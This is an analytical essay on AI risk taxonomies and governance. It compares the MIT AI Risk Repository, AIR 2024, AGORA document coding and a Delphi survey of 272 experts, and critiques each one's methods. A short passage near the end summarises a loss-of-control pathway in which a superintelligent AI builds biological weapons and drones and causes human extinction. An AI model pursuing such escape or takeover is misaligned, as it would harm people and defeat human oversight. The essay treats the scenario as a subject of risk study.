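The best argument for a loose definition of risk is that a strict one would have left the Repository nearly empty. If Slattery and colleagues had used Guide 51's definition, each entry would have needed a harm to people, property or the environment, with some estimate of its probability and severity. Few of the 74 frameworks offer that, and much of the literature on discrimination would have been excluded even with perfect estimates, because the harms it describes fall outside the definition. Under ISO 31000, the team would have had to ask whose objectives were at stake, which lists written for society as a whole seldom make clear. Their looser wording let them collect the lists before settling disagreements about the contents.

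Mixing levels can also be practical. A hospital can test a chatbot for reliability and a regulator can address a race between developers, but neither can do much with an entry labelled only "bleeding".

The argument against tolerating different definitions is strongest where the words have legal or financial consequences. Slattery and colleagues suggest that the Repository's 1,725 examples could help regulators make vague terms such as "harm" and "high-risk AI systems" concrete. The Repository is poorly suited to this. Its list includes competitive dynamics, which can lead to harm but are not themselves a harm. The EU AI Act also decides which systems are high-risk largely by what people use them for, which the Repository's two taxonomies don't record.

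Kaplan's committee let authors define risk in their own way as long as they explained it, and Aven and colleagues accepted only definitions that they found logical, precise and understandable. A category name copied into a spreadsheet meets neither condition if the original author never said whether it meant a cause or a harm.

A compromise would be to keep the loose definition and label each entry by whether its source presents it as a condition, an event or a harm. Coders would mark "lack of transparency" as a condition and "unfair discrimination" as a harm. They would have to mark many other entries as unclear, as they already do for intent and timing, but users could then compare harms with harms. This would take far less work than building an ontology.

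## Do governments, companies and academics list different risks?

Governments, companies and academics do list different risks, but the kind of document seems to matter at least as much as the kind of author. Companies mostly set out risks in usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, while governments use laws and orders, and academics use papers. A usage policy may leave out job losses because the company doesn't care about them, or because no customer could break a rule against them.

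### How AIR 2024 combined laws and usage policies

The most direct comparison is AIR 2024, a taxonomy of 314 risk types. In *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng and colleagues (2024) chose government texts with at least some binding restrictions on generative AI, and company policies that list forbidden uses in detail.

| Source | Documents |
|---|---|
| European Union | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), AI Act |
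| United States | President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 |
| China | Three sets of rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, one on ethics review, and a security standard for generative AI |
| Companies | 16 usage policies, terms of service and model licences from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu |

Zeng and colleagues read every document line by line and sorted the risks by hand, because a language model might have invented some. In one case, OpenAI forbade customers from giving tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models forbade the unlicensed practice of professions, including law, medicine, accounting and finance, and misleading claims of expertise in areas such as government services. Zeng and colleagues merged the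 parts that matched and kept accounting and government services as separate items that only Google mentioned.

They then grouped the items upwards. These ones went into "advice in heavily regulated industries", which joined two similar categories under "operational misuses", which in turn went under "system and operational risks". The result has four levels:

| Top level | Second level | Third level | Fourth level |
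|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal and rights risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 |

The total of 314 is inflated because 132 of the risks (42%) come from combining lists. For discrimination, Zeng and colleagues combined 20 protected characteristics, such as caste and pregnancy, with three kinds of discriminatory activity to get 60 risks. They got another 72 by combining kinds of privacy violation with kinds of sensitive data. This is a sensible way to plan tests, and the benchmark *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the same categories. But a single new characteristic in one company's policy would add three risks to the taxonomy. The third level, with 45 categories, is better for comparing documents, and Zeng and colleagues mostly use that level.

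### Overlap between the companies

Zeng and colleagues arranged the 16 company documents into 13 sets. OpenAI, Meta, Google and DeepSeek each have two sets, so "12 of 13 sets" does not mean 12 companies. One of OpenAI's sets is a 2023 policy that the other had already replaced.

All 13 sets include four of the 45 categories: privacy violations, sensitive data, harassment, and other criminal activity. Three more appear in all but one set: celebrating suffering, monetised sexual content and child sexual abuse content. Only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, mention offensive language, disrupting social order, unfair market practices and "fraudulent schemes". Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, mentions non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's newer policy includes discouraging people from voting. No company mentions disempowering workers.

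The agreement is weaker on specifics. AIR 2024 divides harassment into 11 kinds, from bullying to doxxing (publishing somebody's private details), and no company lists more than six of them.

DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each cover over 70% of the 45 categories, with a passing mention counting as half. Zeng and colleagues point out that these figures do not measure what a company does about a risk, and that some of the extra categories in Chinese policies, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. Short policies can also forbid a lot. Mistral had no specific rules on societal risks such as fraud or political manipulation, but it banned illegal content in general, which would include much of the same behaviour.

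All these counts date from mid-2024, and usage policies change often. When OpenAI rewrote its policy in January 2024, it dropped the categories on depicting violence and on military uses, shortened its descriptions of some kinds of fraud, and wrote more about political manipulation. Zeng and colleagues called their taxonomy a work in progress and said they planned to update it. The finding about non-consensual nudity is probably the most out of date, because several companies that then mainly sold text models have since added image generation.

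### Overlap between jurisdictions

At the third level, Zeng and colleagues found 23 categories in the EU's documents and 23 in China's. For the United States they give 20 in one place and 16 in another. They report that all three jurisdictions share seven categories, but they name ten. Three of the ten cover automated decision-making, unsafe autonomous operation, and advice in fields such as medicine and law. Two cover privacy and sensitive data. The other five are discrimination, misrepresentation, unfair competition, breaches of particular rights, and crime in general.

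The charts that could resolve the conflicting numbers are in the same paper, so the safest conclusion is that the three share between seven and ten of the 45.

Each jurisdiction also has concerns of its own. The Chinese rules are the only ones to list disrupting social order as a risk. The EU's AI Act is the only government text in AIR 2024 that covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty. Only the American order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, listed harm to workers, including "undue worker surveillance" and worse jobs.

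The EU's 23 categories include risks that appear only in recitals, the non-binding explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Only seven categories come with mandatory requirements in the AI Act. The comparison with companies is uneven because Zeng and colleagues counted recitals but left out company documents that aren't prohibitions, such as the frameworks in which developers say when a model would be too dangerous to release.

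Zeng and colleagues also tested whether companies follow the law in the country where they operate. China's 2023 measures on generative AI contain 20 of the categories, and the paper reports that DeepSeek and Baidu each cover more than 90% of them. Two categories are missing from the companies' policies: advice in regulated industries and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems. If both companies omit both, each covers exactly 90%, so the claim is slightly too strong. Both companies address these two categories with a disclaimer that users bear the risks themselves.

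### Are company lists really broader?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the companies' policies, taken together, list many more risks than the governments' rules do. The nine companies together cover 44 of the 45 categories, all except disempowering workers. Zeng and colleagues infer that governments may be able to add requirements without further burdening some companies.

This inference is weak for three reasons. First, the choice of documents makes company policies look more detailed than they generally are. Zeng and colleagues left out Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI because their policies were too general to add any categories, but they could not leave out the EU on those grounds.

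Second, governments can rely on other laws. Child sexual abuse material and fraud were already crimes before generative AI existed, so a law about AI doesn't need to mention them. A company's usage policy has to list them, because the company wants a contractual reason to close the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

Third, it's much easier to forbid something than to prevent it. A company can add "do not write malware" to its terms in an afternoon. A law requiring the company to test whether its model writes malware, and to fix it if so, would impose a real burden even though the company's policy already listed that risk.

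### Why the type of document matters

Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to score rental applications, and it gives lower scores to people from a certain neighbourhood. The developer's usage policy can forbid the landlord from discriminating or from letting a machine decide on its own. A law can do the same, and can also place duties on the developer, such as checking the training data. An academic paper can list these problems and add that nobody can explain the scores, and that thousands of landlords using the same chatbot might make segregation worse. A paper can include that last effect even though nobody in particular could break a rule against it.

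So a usage policy tends to list bad things people do, while a law lists duties and a paper lists whatever its author finds worrying. AIR 2024 turns all of its sources into one kind of list. "Automated decision-making", for example, covers both a company's ban on certain uses by customers and the GDPR's protection for people whom automated systems profile. Grouping them shows that companies and governments have similar systems in mind, but it hides that the first is a rule for customers and the second is a right against whoever runs the system, which is sometimes the company itself.

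Even within one company, the risks listed can depend on the type of document. DeepSeek's licence for a downloadable model names far fewer risks than the terms for its online service. The company may see little use in rules it can't enforce, since it can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers. But Meta's licence for its Llama models is more detailed than the terms for its online assistant, possibly because a licence is its only control over a downloaded model, whereas it can filter what its assistant writes. Two companies are too few to say which pattern is normal.

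### What 1,000 governance documents cover

AIR 2024 has only eight government texts, while MIT and CSET's project classifies over 1,000 documents from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. According to *Introducing AGORA*, AGORA held several hundred documents when it launched in July 2024. It covers texts that directly address AI and usually leaves out general laws that also apply to it.

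The researchers used a language model to read the documents. In an October 2025 pilot, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. CSET reports that they chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran it on more than 950 documents. For the April 2026 version, they used a snapshot of the archive from 23 March. According to a Substack summary of the April report, they also replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one and revised the prompts to reduce the model's overconfidence.

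The model gives each document a score for each of the Repository's 24 subdomains. A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, and 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A score of 3 requires clear procedures, usually set out in a paragraph or more. The model also records which sectors, actors and stages of development the document addresses, what kinds of AI it covers, and whether it is in force.

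The method has been tested on only six documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation study as still under way. The Initiative warns that the model tends to count documents as covering a risk when they only use the language of governance. The worst case is "governance failure", which ranked among the most covered risks. On one of the project's dashboards, the Initiative says this result is unreliable because the model doesn't understand the category well enough.

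Most of the documents are also American, and most of those are federal. According to the Substack summary, the model classified the great majority as binding law, but only 44% of these are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. A large part of the archive therefore shows what lawmakers wanted to do.

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used the project's data to study the 684 federal documents with major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows their counts as percentages beside the Repository's figures given earlier.

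| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Of those, share with detailed coverage | Repository frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 49% | 22% | 34% |
| Governance failure | 39% | 40% | 27% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 38% | 27% | 56% |
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 16% | 21% |
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 26% | 56% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 43% | 60% |
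| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 43% | 63% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 26% | 49% |
| Toxic content | 6% | 45% | 33% |
| Environmental harm | 6% | 5% | 38% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 19% | 44% |
| Power centralisation | 3% | 5% | 41% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0% | n/a | 3% |

Lower percentages are to be expected for the federal documents, because few of them set out to list risks. They mention fewer than four of the 24 subdomains on average, against a median of eight for the frameworks. One of the 684 documents is a section of a flood-forecasting act about research fellowships, which mentions AI as a possible research topic and has no reason to cover toxic content.

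The Repository's frameworks and the federal documents rank risks differently. Unfair discrimination comes first in the frameworks but twelfth in the federal documents, and power centralisation falls from eighth to 21st. Security weaknesses rank higher in the federal documents, where they come first.

Competitive dynamics is harder to interpret. In the Repository it means that developers race each other and cut corners on safety. Many federal documents say that America must stay ahead of other countries in AI, and a model that classifies too loosely might count some of these as covering the risk, although they arguably encourage the race. The low share with detailed coverage is consistent with this, but confirming it would require reading a sample of the 251 documents.

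Hung and colleagues found that, for every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it describe detailed measures. They suggest that the documents' writers may have wanted to keep the rules flexible, or may have acknowledged risks without intending to do much about them.

### Where each group puts the same subjects

The three groups agree most on misuse. Attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems each appear in more than 10 of the 13 sets of company policies in AIR 2024. Most of the Repository's frameworks also include cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The federal share is only 16%, but federal documents that raise misuse are more likely than usual to include detailed measures.

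Usage policies are by far the most detailed source on content harms. AIR 2024 has 17 third-level categories for content, more than for any other area, and companies supply most of the detail. Federal documents rarely mention toxic content, but when they do, they are more likely to cover it in detail than any other risk in the table. One reason might be that documents that mention harmful content are usually about it, while security gets a passing mention in documents about something else.

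Academic lists include risks to labour and the environment much more often than government or company lists do. None of the 16 second-level categories in AIR 2024 is about the environment. Labour comes under "economic harm", and only the revoked American order put it there. Of the federal documents, 38 mention environmental harm, but only two of those describe detailed measures.

**Loss of control.** The result here depends almost entirely on which documents one picks. The closest category in AIR 2024 is the autonomous unsafe operation of systems, which appears in 6 of the 13 sets of company policies and covers putting models in charge of machinery or infrastructure. Usage policies govern what customers do, so one wouldn't expect them to cover an AI system escaping human control. That risk appears instead in companies' own safety frameworks, which AIR 2024 excluded. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional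 Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that these frameworks generally assess models for dangerous capabilities, and that the industry's Frontier Model Forum has settled on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

Governments have also begun to name loss of control. Chin describes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Zeng and colleagues wrote their paper before the code was drafted. Anyone who repeated their study now would find loss of control among the risks that governments list, and perhaps among those that companies list too, if they counted the safety frameworks.

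*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attempts this wider comparison. It scores 21 laws, company frameworks and international declarations from 0 to 3 on 29 risks. On alignment and control, Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 and the EU's AI Act 1.3. On economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's zero. One person assigned the scores, although the excerpts behind them are public. The post concludes that companies handle the risks that overlap with their commercial interests and ignore those they help to cause, such as market concentration. That may be right, but market concentration also has no obvious place in a document about when to release a model.

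### What companies and academics study

Comparing research papers removes part of this problem, because company and university researchers write the same kind of document. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model used the titles and abstracts to identify 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and assign each to one of eight categories.

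The companies concentrated on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing, and did far less work on ethics and bias than the universities did. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect what happens after release. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and behaviour, and found them in only 6% of the 3,578 university papers and 4% of the 1,527 company papers. These totals are lower than the raw counts because each institution got only a fraction of a shared paper.

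Neither group therefore did much of this work, and the gap between them is small. It also isn't uniform, as one can see by adjusting for the fact that universities published more than twice as many papers:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
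| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Factual accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behavioural effects, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about twice as much as universities on accuracy and about the same on behaviour and auditing. The numbers are small, so the last two rows show little more than that there is no large gap. The keywords are also crude. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so one about diagnosing cancer from scans might not count. For the medical row, Strauss and colleagues give 57 university papers in their text and 53 in their table. They also name three different OpenAI models in different places as the one that did the sorting.

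Strauss and colleagues measured what people research, not what they would list as risks. Research done before a model's release can also address risks that arise afterwards. For example, a company that tests whether its unreleased model will help people write phishing emails is doing pre-deployment work on what the Repository would call a post-deployment risk. Strauss and colleagues also suspect that companies know a great deal about how people use their products but don't publish it. They argue that the firms with the best records of real use have the least reason to share them, because the records could be used against the firms in court.

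Companies' priorities matter even though universities publish more, because company papers are cited more. In the same study, the companies' 1,527 papers had nearly 120,000 citations, while the universities' 3,578 papers had about 79,000. Even on medical settings, the nine company papers had more citations than the 53 university papers.

### Interest, legal remit and expertise

Different groups may list different risks for three plausible reasons. They may leave out risks that would be inconvenient for them (interest), list only what they have the power to control (legal remit), or write about what they know (expertise). These reasons often lead to the same omissions. For example, a company that doesn't mention market concentration has an interest in not mentioning it, no power to regulate it, and few staff who study it. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where they would lead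 to different lists.

Of the three explanations, legal remit has the best evidence. DeepSeek and Baidu sell similar products to OpenAI and Anthropic, but they operate under Chinese law and are the only companies in the study that forbid disrupting social order. DeepSeek was also the only one to serve China, the EU and the United States, and it covered the most categories. Expertise seems unlikely to explain this. The federal documents show a similar pattern. Hung and colleagues found that 415 of the 684 mention national security and 392 mention public administration, and that over two thirds of those mentions come with detailed measures. Only 93 mention finance. The federal government can easily direct its own agencies, while banks already have their own regulators and are covered by general laws that AGORA mostly leaves out.

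The clearest example of expertise shaping a list of risks is Stability AI's rule on non-consensual nudity, because in 2024 a company that made image generators had more reason to know about the problem than one that made chatbots. Hung and colleagues suggest that a lack of technical expertise helps to explain why only nine federal documents mention multi-agent risks. However, security attacks on AI systems are also highly technical, and almost half of the documents mention them. This is probably because governments have had cybersecurity agencies for decades but have no agencies for groups of AI agents. If so, lawmakers write about risks that an existing institution handles, partly because of its expertise and partly because of its remit.

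Self-interest is the hardest explanation to demonstrate. The rules of all three jurisdictions cover unfair market practices, but among the companies, only the two Chinese ones include them in their policies. This is consistent with Western companies preferring not to raise the subject of competition, but usage policies only govern customers, and most worries about competition in AI concern developers. Worker surveillance is a better test, because a customer can use a model to spy on staff and a policy could easily forbid it. The scope of usage policies therefore can't explain why the companies don't mention it. They may have left it out because employers are their customers, or because they thought their privacy rules already covered it.

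Strauss and colleagues attribute the priorities of corporate research to commercial incentives and a belief in existential risk. Their data fit this only partly. Inaccurate answers annoy paying customers, so commercial incentives would explain why companies study accuracy so much. But the lack of medical papers from companies could as easily reflect a difference in expertise, because several of the universities have medical schools and hospitals. And a count of papers can't show that anyone believes in existential risk, or that this belief changed what they studied.

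Google is the clearest example of one company listing different risks in different kinds of document. According to Zeng and colleagues, its usage policies address only two or three of the societal risks in AIR 2024. Yet Weidinger's taxonomy, written mostly by researchers at Google's DeepMind, has a whole area for environmental and socioeconomic harms. The same corporate group can therefore include job losses in a paper and omit them from a contract.

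The Repository would allow a larger test. Its 74 frameworks include government and industry reports as well as academic papers, so someone could label each by type of author and compare the risks each type covers. The selection rules already exclude usage policies and most laws, which would make the comparison fairer. Some labels would require judgment, since a paper by Weidinger's group could count as either corporate or academic. If counted as corporate, that group's three taxonomies would make up a noticeable share of a fairly small category.

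## Which of the catalogued risks are most likely and most severe?

The Repository can't be used to identify the most likely or most severe risks, because its entries include no estimates of likelihood or severity. Slattery and colleagues also couldn't capture how risks affect one another, and the database has no field for exposure, meaning how many people or organisations a risk could reach.

An invented online shop shows why this matters. The shop has 100,000 customers and a chatbot that answers their questions.

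| Risk | Frameworks that list it | Chance in a year | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot insults a customer | 40 | 1 in 100 for each customer | $5 | $5,000 |
| The chatbot gives a customer false information | 25 | 1 in 10,000 for each customer | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| An attacker uses the chatbot to steal the customer database | 10 | 1 in 50 for the shop | $5 million | $100,000 |

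Frameworks list insults most often, but the theft has 20 times the expected loss. That loss depends on exposure, and it falls to zero if the shop never connects the chatbot to its database, although ten frameworks still list theft. The risks also interact, because an attacker who gets in could change the chatbot's answers and make false information more likely. Severity matters apart from expected loss, since one theft might bankrupt a shop that could survive a thousand insults a year.

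### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that rated the Repository's 24 subdomains. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. Slattery was on the core team. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team reports that the bank had no influence on the data, analysis or conclusions.

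The 272 experts came from 37 countries. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications or similar contributions on AI risk. The team recruited them through direct invitations, referrals from participants, a public sign-up form and professional networks. It could track responses only for the invitations and referrals, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey.

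The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the written reasons, and could revise their own answers. The survey carried over each person's earlier answers, so experts only had to enter changes. In total, 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds.

Each expert estimated severity only for risks they claimed to know about. The number who did ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. At most 120 rated dangerous capabilities and at most 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks, so none of the headline probabilities comes from all 272 experts.

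The severity scale had five levels and covered ten areas of harm. Three of the areas look like this, slightly shortened:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
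| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. If an expert gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points, from least to most severe, their probability of catastrophe would be 15% and their mean severity would be 3.15 out of 5.

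They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The team kept both descriptions short because it worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people's answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

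### What the experts estimated

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
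| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% after mitigation: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or higher. The figure for AI systems pursuing their own goals fell from about 17% to 9%.

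The order of the top five risks means little, because their mean severities differ by only 0.05 points and the intervals overlap. The interval for false information includes values below 10%. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

The experts' ranking of risks differs a good deal from how often frameworks mention them. Competitive dynamics appear in only 21% of the Repository's frameworks and dangerous capabilities in 26%, yet both are in the experts' top five. More frameworks mention unfair discrimination than any other risk, but it is not in the top five.

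The largest drops after mitigation were mostly for risks that started with high probabilities. Experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or the probabilities may have had more room to fall. The study's design can't separate these explanations, so it's hard to interpret how much the mitigations helped.

Experts also rated how vulnerable seven types of actor were to each risk and how responsible they were for addressing it. They rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and companies that provide computing power, cloud services or data as the least. They rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies as the most responsible. Of 14 sectors, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable across most risks.

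Experts agreed most about vulnerability at the extremes of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the actor-risk pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. It also required more than 60% of answers to match the median exactly according to the paper's main text, or more than 50% according to its supplement, so the shares may depend on which rule the team applied.

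### Why the probabilities can't be added

The 18 risks aren't independent and often overlap, so their individual probabilities can't simply be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. Adding 10% for each gives 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but that figure would mislead too.

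Suppose a developer rushes out a model to beat a competitor, and a terrorist uses it to make a biological weapon that kills two million people. This one event could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If every catastrophe the experts imagined overlapped in this way, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for a single risk. If the catastrophes were mostly separate, it could be close to 100%. The experts' ratings don't determine where in this range the overall chance lies.

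Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and caution against reading the results as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. The press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) repeats this warning, then quotes Neil Thompson, who finds it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% probability "across so many areas". His concern is reasonable, but the number of areas adds less evidence than it appears to, since several may describe the same disaster.

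The paper's supplement also says that the team chose the taxonomy partly because its makers designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, so that experts could rate clearly distinct risks. This conflicts with the main text, which says that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice. The main text is right, and Slattery and colleagues, who made the taxonomy, say that the domains are not mutually exclusive.

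### How far to trust the numbers

The experts may be more worried than their colleagues. Many volunteered, most people who received invitations or referrals didn't complete the survey, and each expert rated only risks in their own specialities, where they may be most concerned. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were European or North American. The sample included only nine people from companies developing the most advanced AI and twelve from governments.

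Expertise in AI risk also does not imply skill at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but these are for events that kill more than 800 million people, so lower numbers are to be expected.

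The paper describes its results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so its estimates could still be nearly ten times too high. The comparison it cites is also loose. It is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and the Delphi study's deaths threshold is a thousand times higher.

The survey format may have inflated some estimates of catastrophe. Someone with no idea how severe a risk will be might spread their points evenly across the five severity levels, which would give a 20% chance of catastrophe. Some experts probably did something like this, at least partly, which might help explain why they gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation. One expert commented that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within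 five years.

The published figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and a tenth puts it at 60%, the average is 6.9% but the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so the medians may be well below the averages.

The scale's "catastrophic" level covers both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000. US regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so by their standards the financial threshold is about a hundred times lower than the threshold for deaths. A loss of $100 billion is also about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, although the scale describes this level as "economic collapse".

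The scale does not make clear whether losses should accumulate over the five years. One expert thought it would be hard to keep the costs of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. A loss of $20 billion in one year is below the catastrophic level, but five such years add up to $100 billion, which reaches it. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm from a flawed system or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. Their example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them from getting transplants. More patients might die with this formula than with a better test, but fewer than with no test at all.

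MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, says that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". It cites guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation on dam safety and from the Army Corps of Engineers. Whether a 10% risk is unacceptable depends on the kind of harm, however. Few people would accept a 10% chance of a million deaths, but it is less clear that they would always reject a 10% chance of losing $100 billion spread across the world.

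A broad category will receive a higher probability than a narrow one. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes malware, autonomous weapons and biological weapons, each of which would have received a lower probability on its own. The wording of the definitions may also matter. Of the 24 definitions, only those of dangerous capabilities and of weapons and cyberattacks mention "mass harm", and these two risks have the highest probabilities of catastrophe in the top five. Reading that a risk may cause mass harm probably makes a million deaths easier to imagine, though experts may well be right to worry about these two risks most.

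The survey was poorly suited to rating some other risks. None of its ten areas of harm included harm to AI systems, so the team left AI welfare out of its main charts and warned that its low ratings don't mean it's unimportant. Harm to animals has the same problem. Experts also couldn't rate risks that the taxonomy doesn't include.

At the end, all 272 experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had chosen three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so the experts shared some priorities. But almost three quarters of them did not choose weapons and cyberattacks.

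The two rankings sometimes differ. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the top concerns but 20th by severity. This could be because the ranking of top concerns also included the views of people outside each speciality, or because experts care about things that the severity scale didn't measure.

Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities come near the top on both measures, which is fair evidence that this group of experts considers them among the worst risks. There is much less evidence that the chance of catastrophe from any of them is close to 20%. Nobody can check the forecasts fully until 2030.

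### Modelling the path from hazard to harm

An expert can estimate a 20% chance of catastrophe without explaining how it would happen. An alternative is to describe the steps between a hazard and a harm and estimate each one.

Chin did the descriptive part for six catastrophic risks. He first characterised each one along seven dimensions. Intent and entity resemble the Repository's labels. The others are:

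- Competency: whether a model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- Polarity: whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting.
- Linearity: whether causes lead directly to effects or through feedback loops.
- Reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of another effect.

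He then set out a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | A model with CBRN capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyber offence | A model with offensive cyber capabilities | A cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations |
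| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI creates biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-intensive data centres | More use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical risk | An unstable international situation | Could be anything | Conflict and war |

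In Chin's path for the biological case, a company develops and releases an AI tool for designing biological agents, and a malicious person then uses it to help design, produce and release such an agent. Laying out these steps shows several places to intervene, from limiting what the tool can do to preparing for a pandemic.

Chin's format works best for attacks. He acknowledges that environmental harm builds up gradually, without a single event, and that almost anything could trigger a war. His path for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, because people who argue for this risk usually don't specify how the AI would physically cause the catastrophe. Some of his labels are also questionable. He classifies the reach of CBRN risks as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved, but a pandemic would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with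 the attack.

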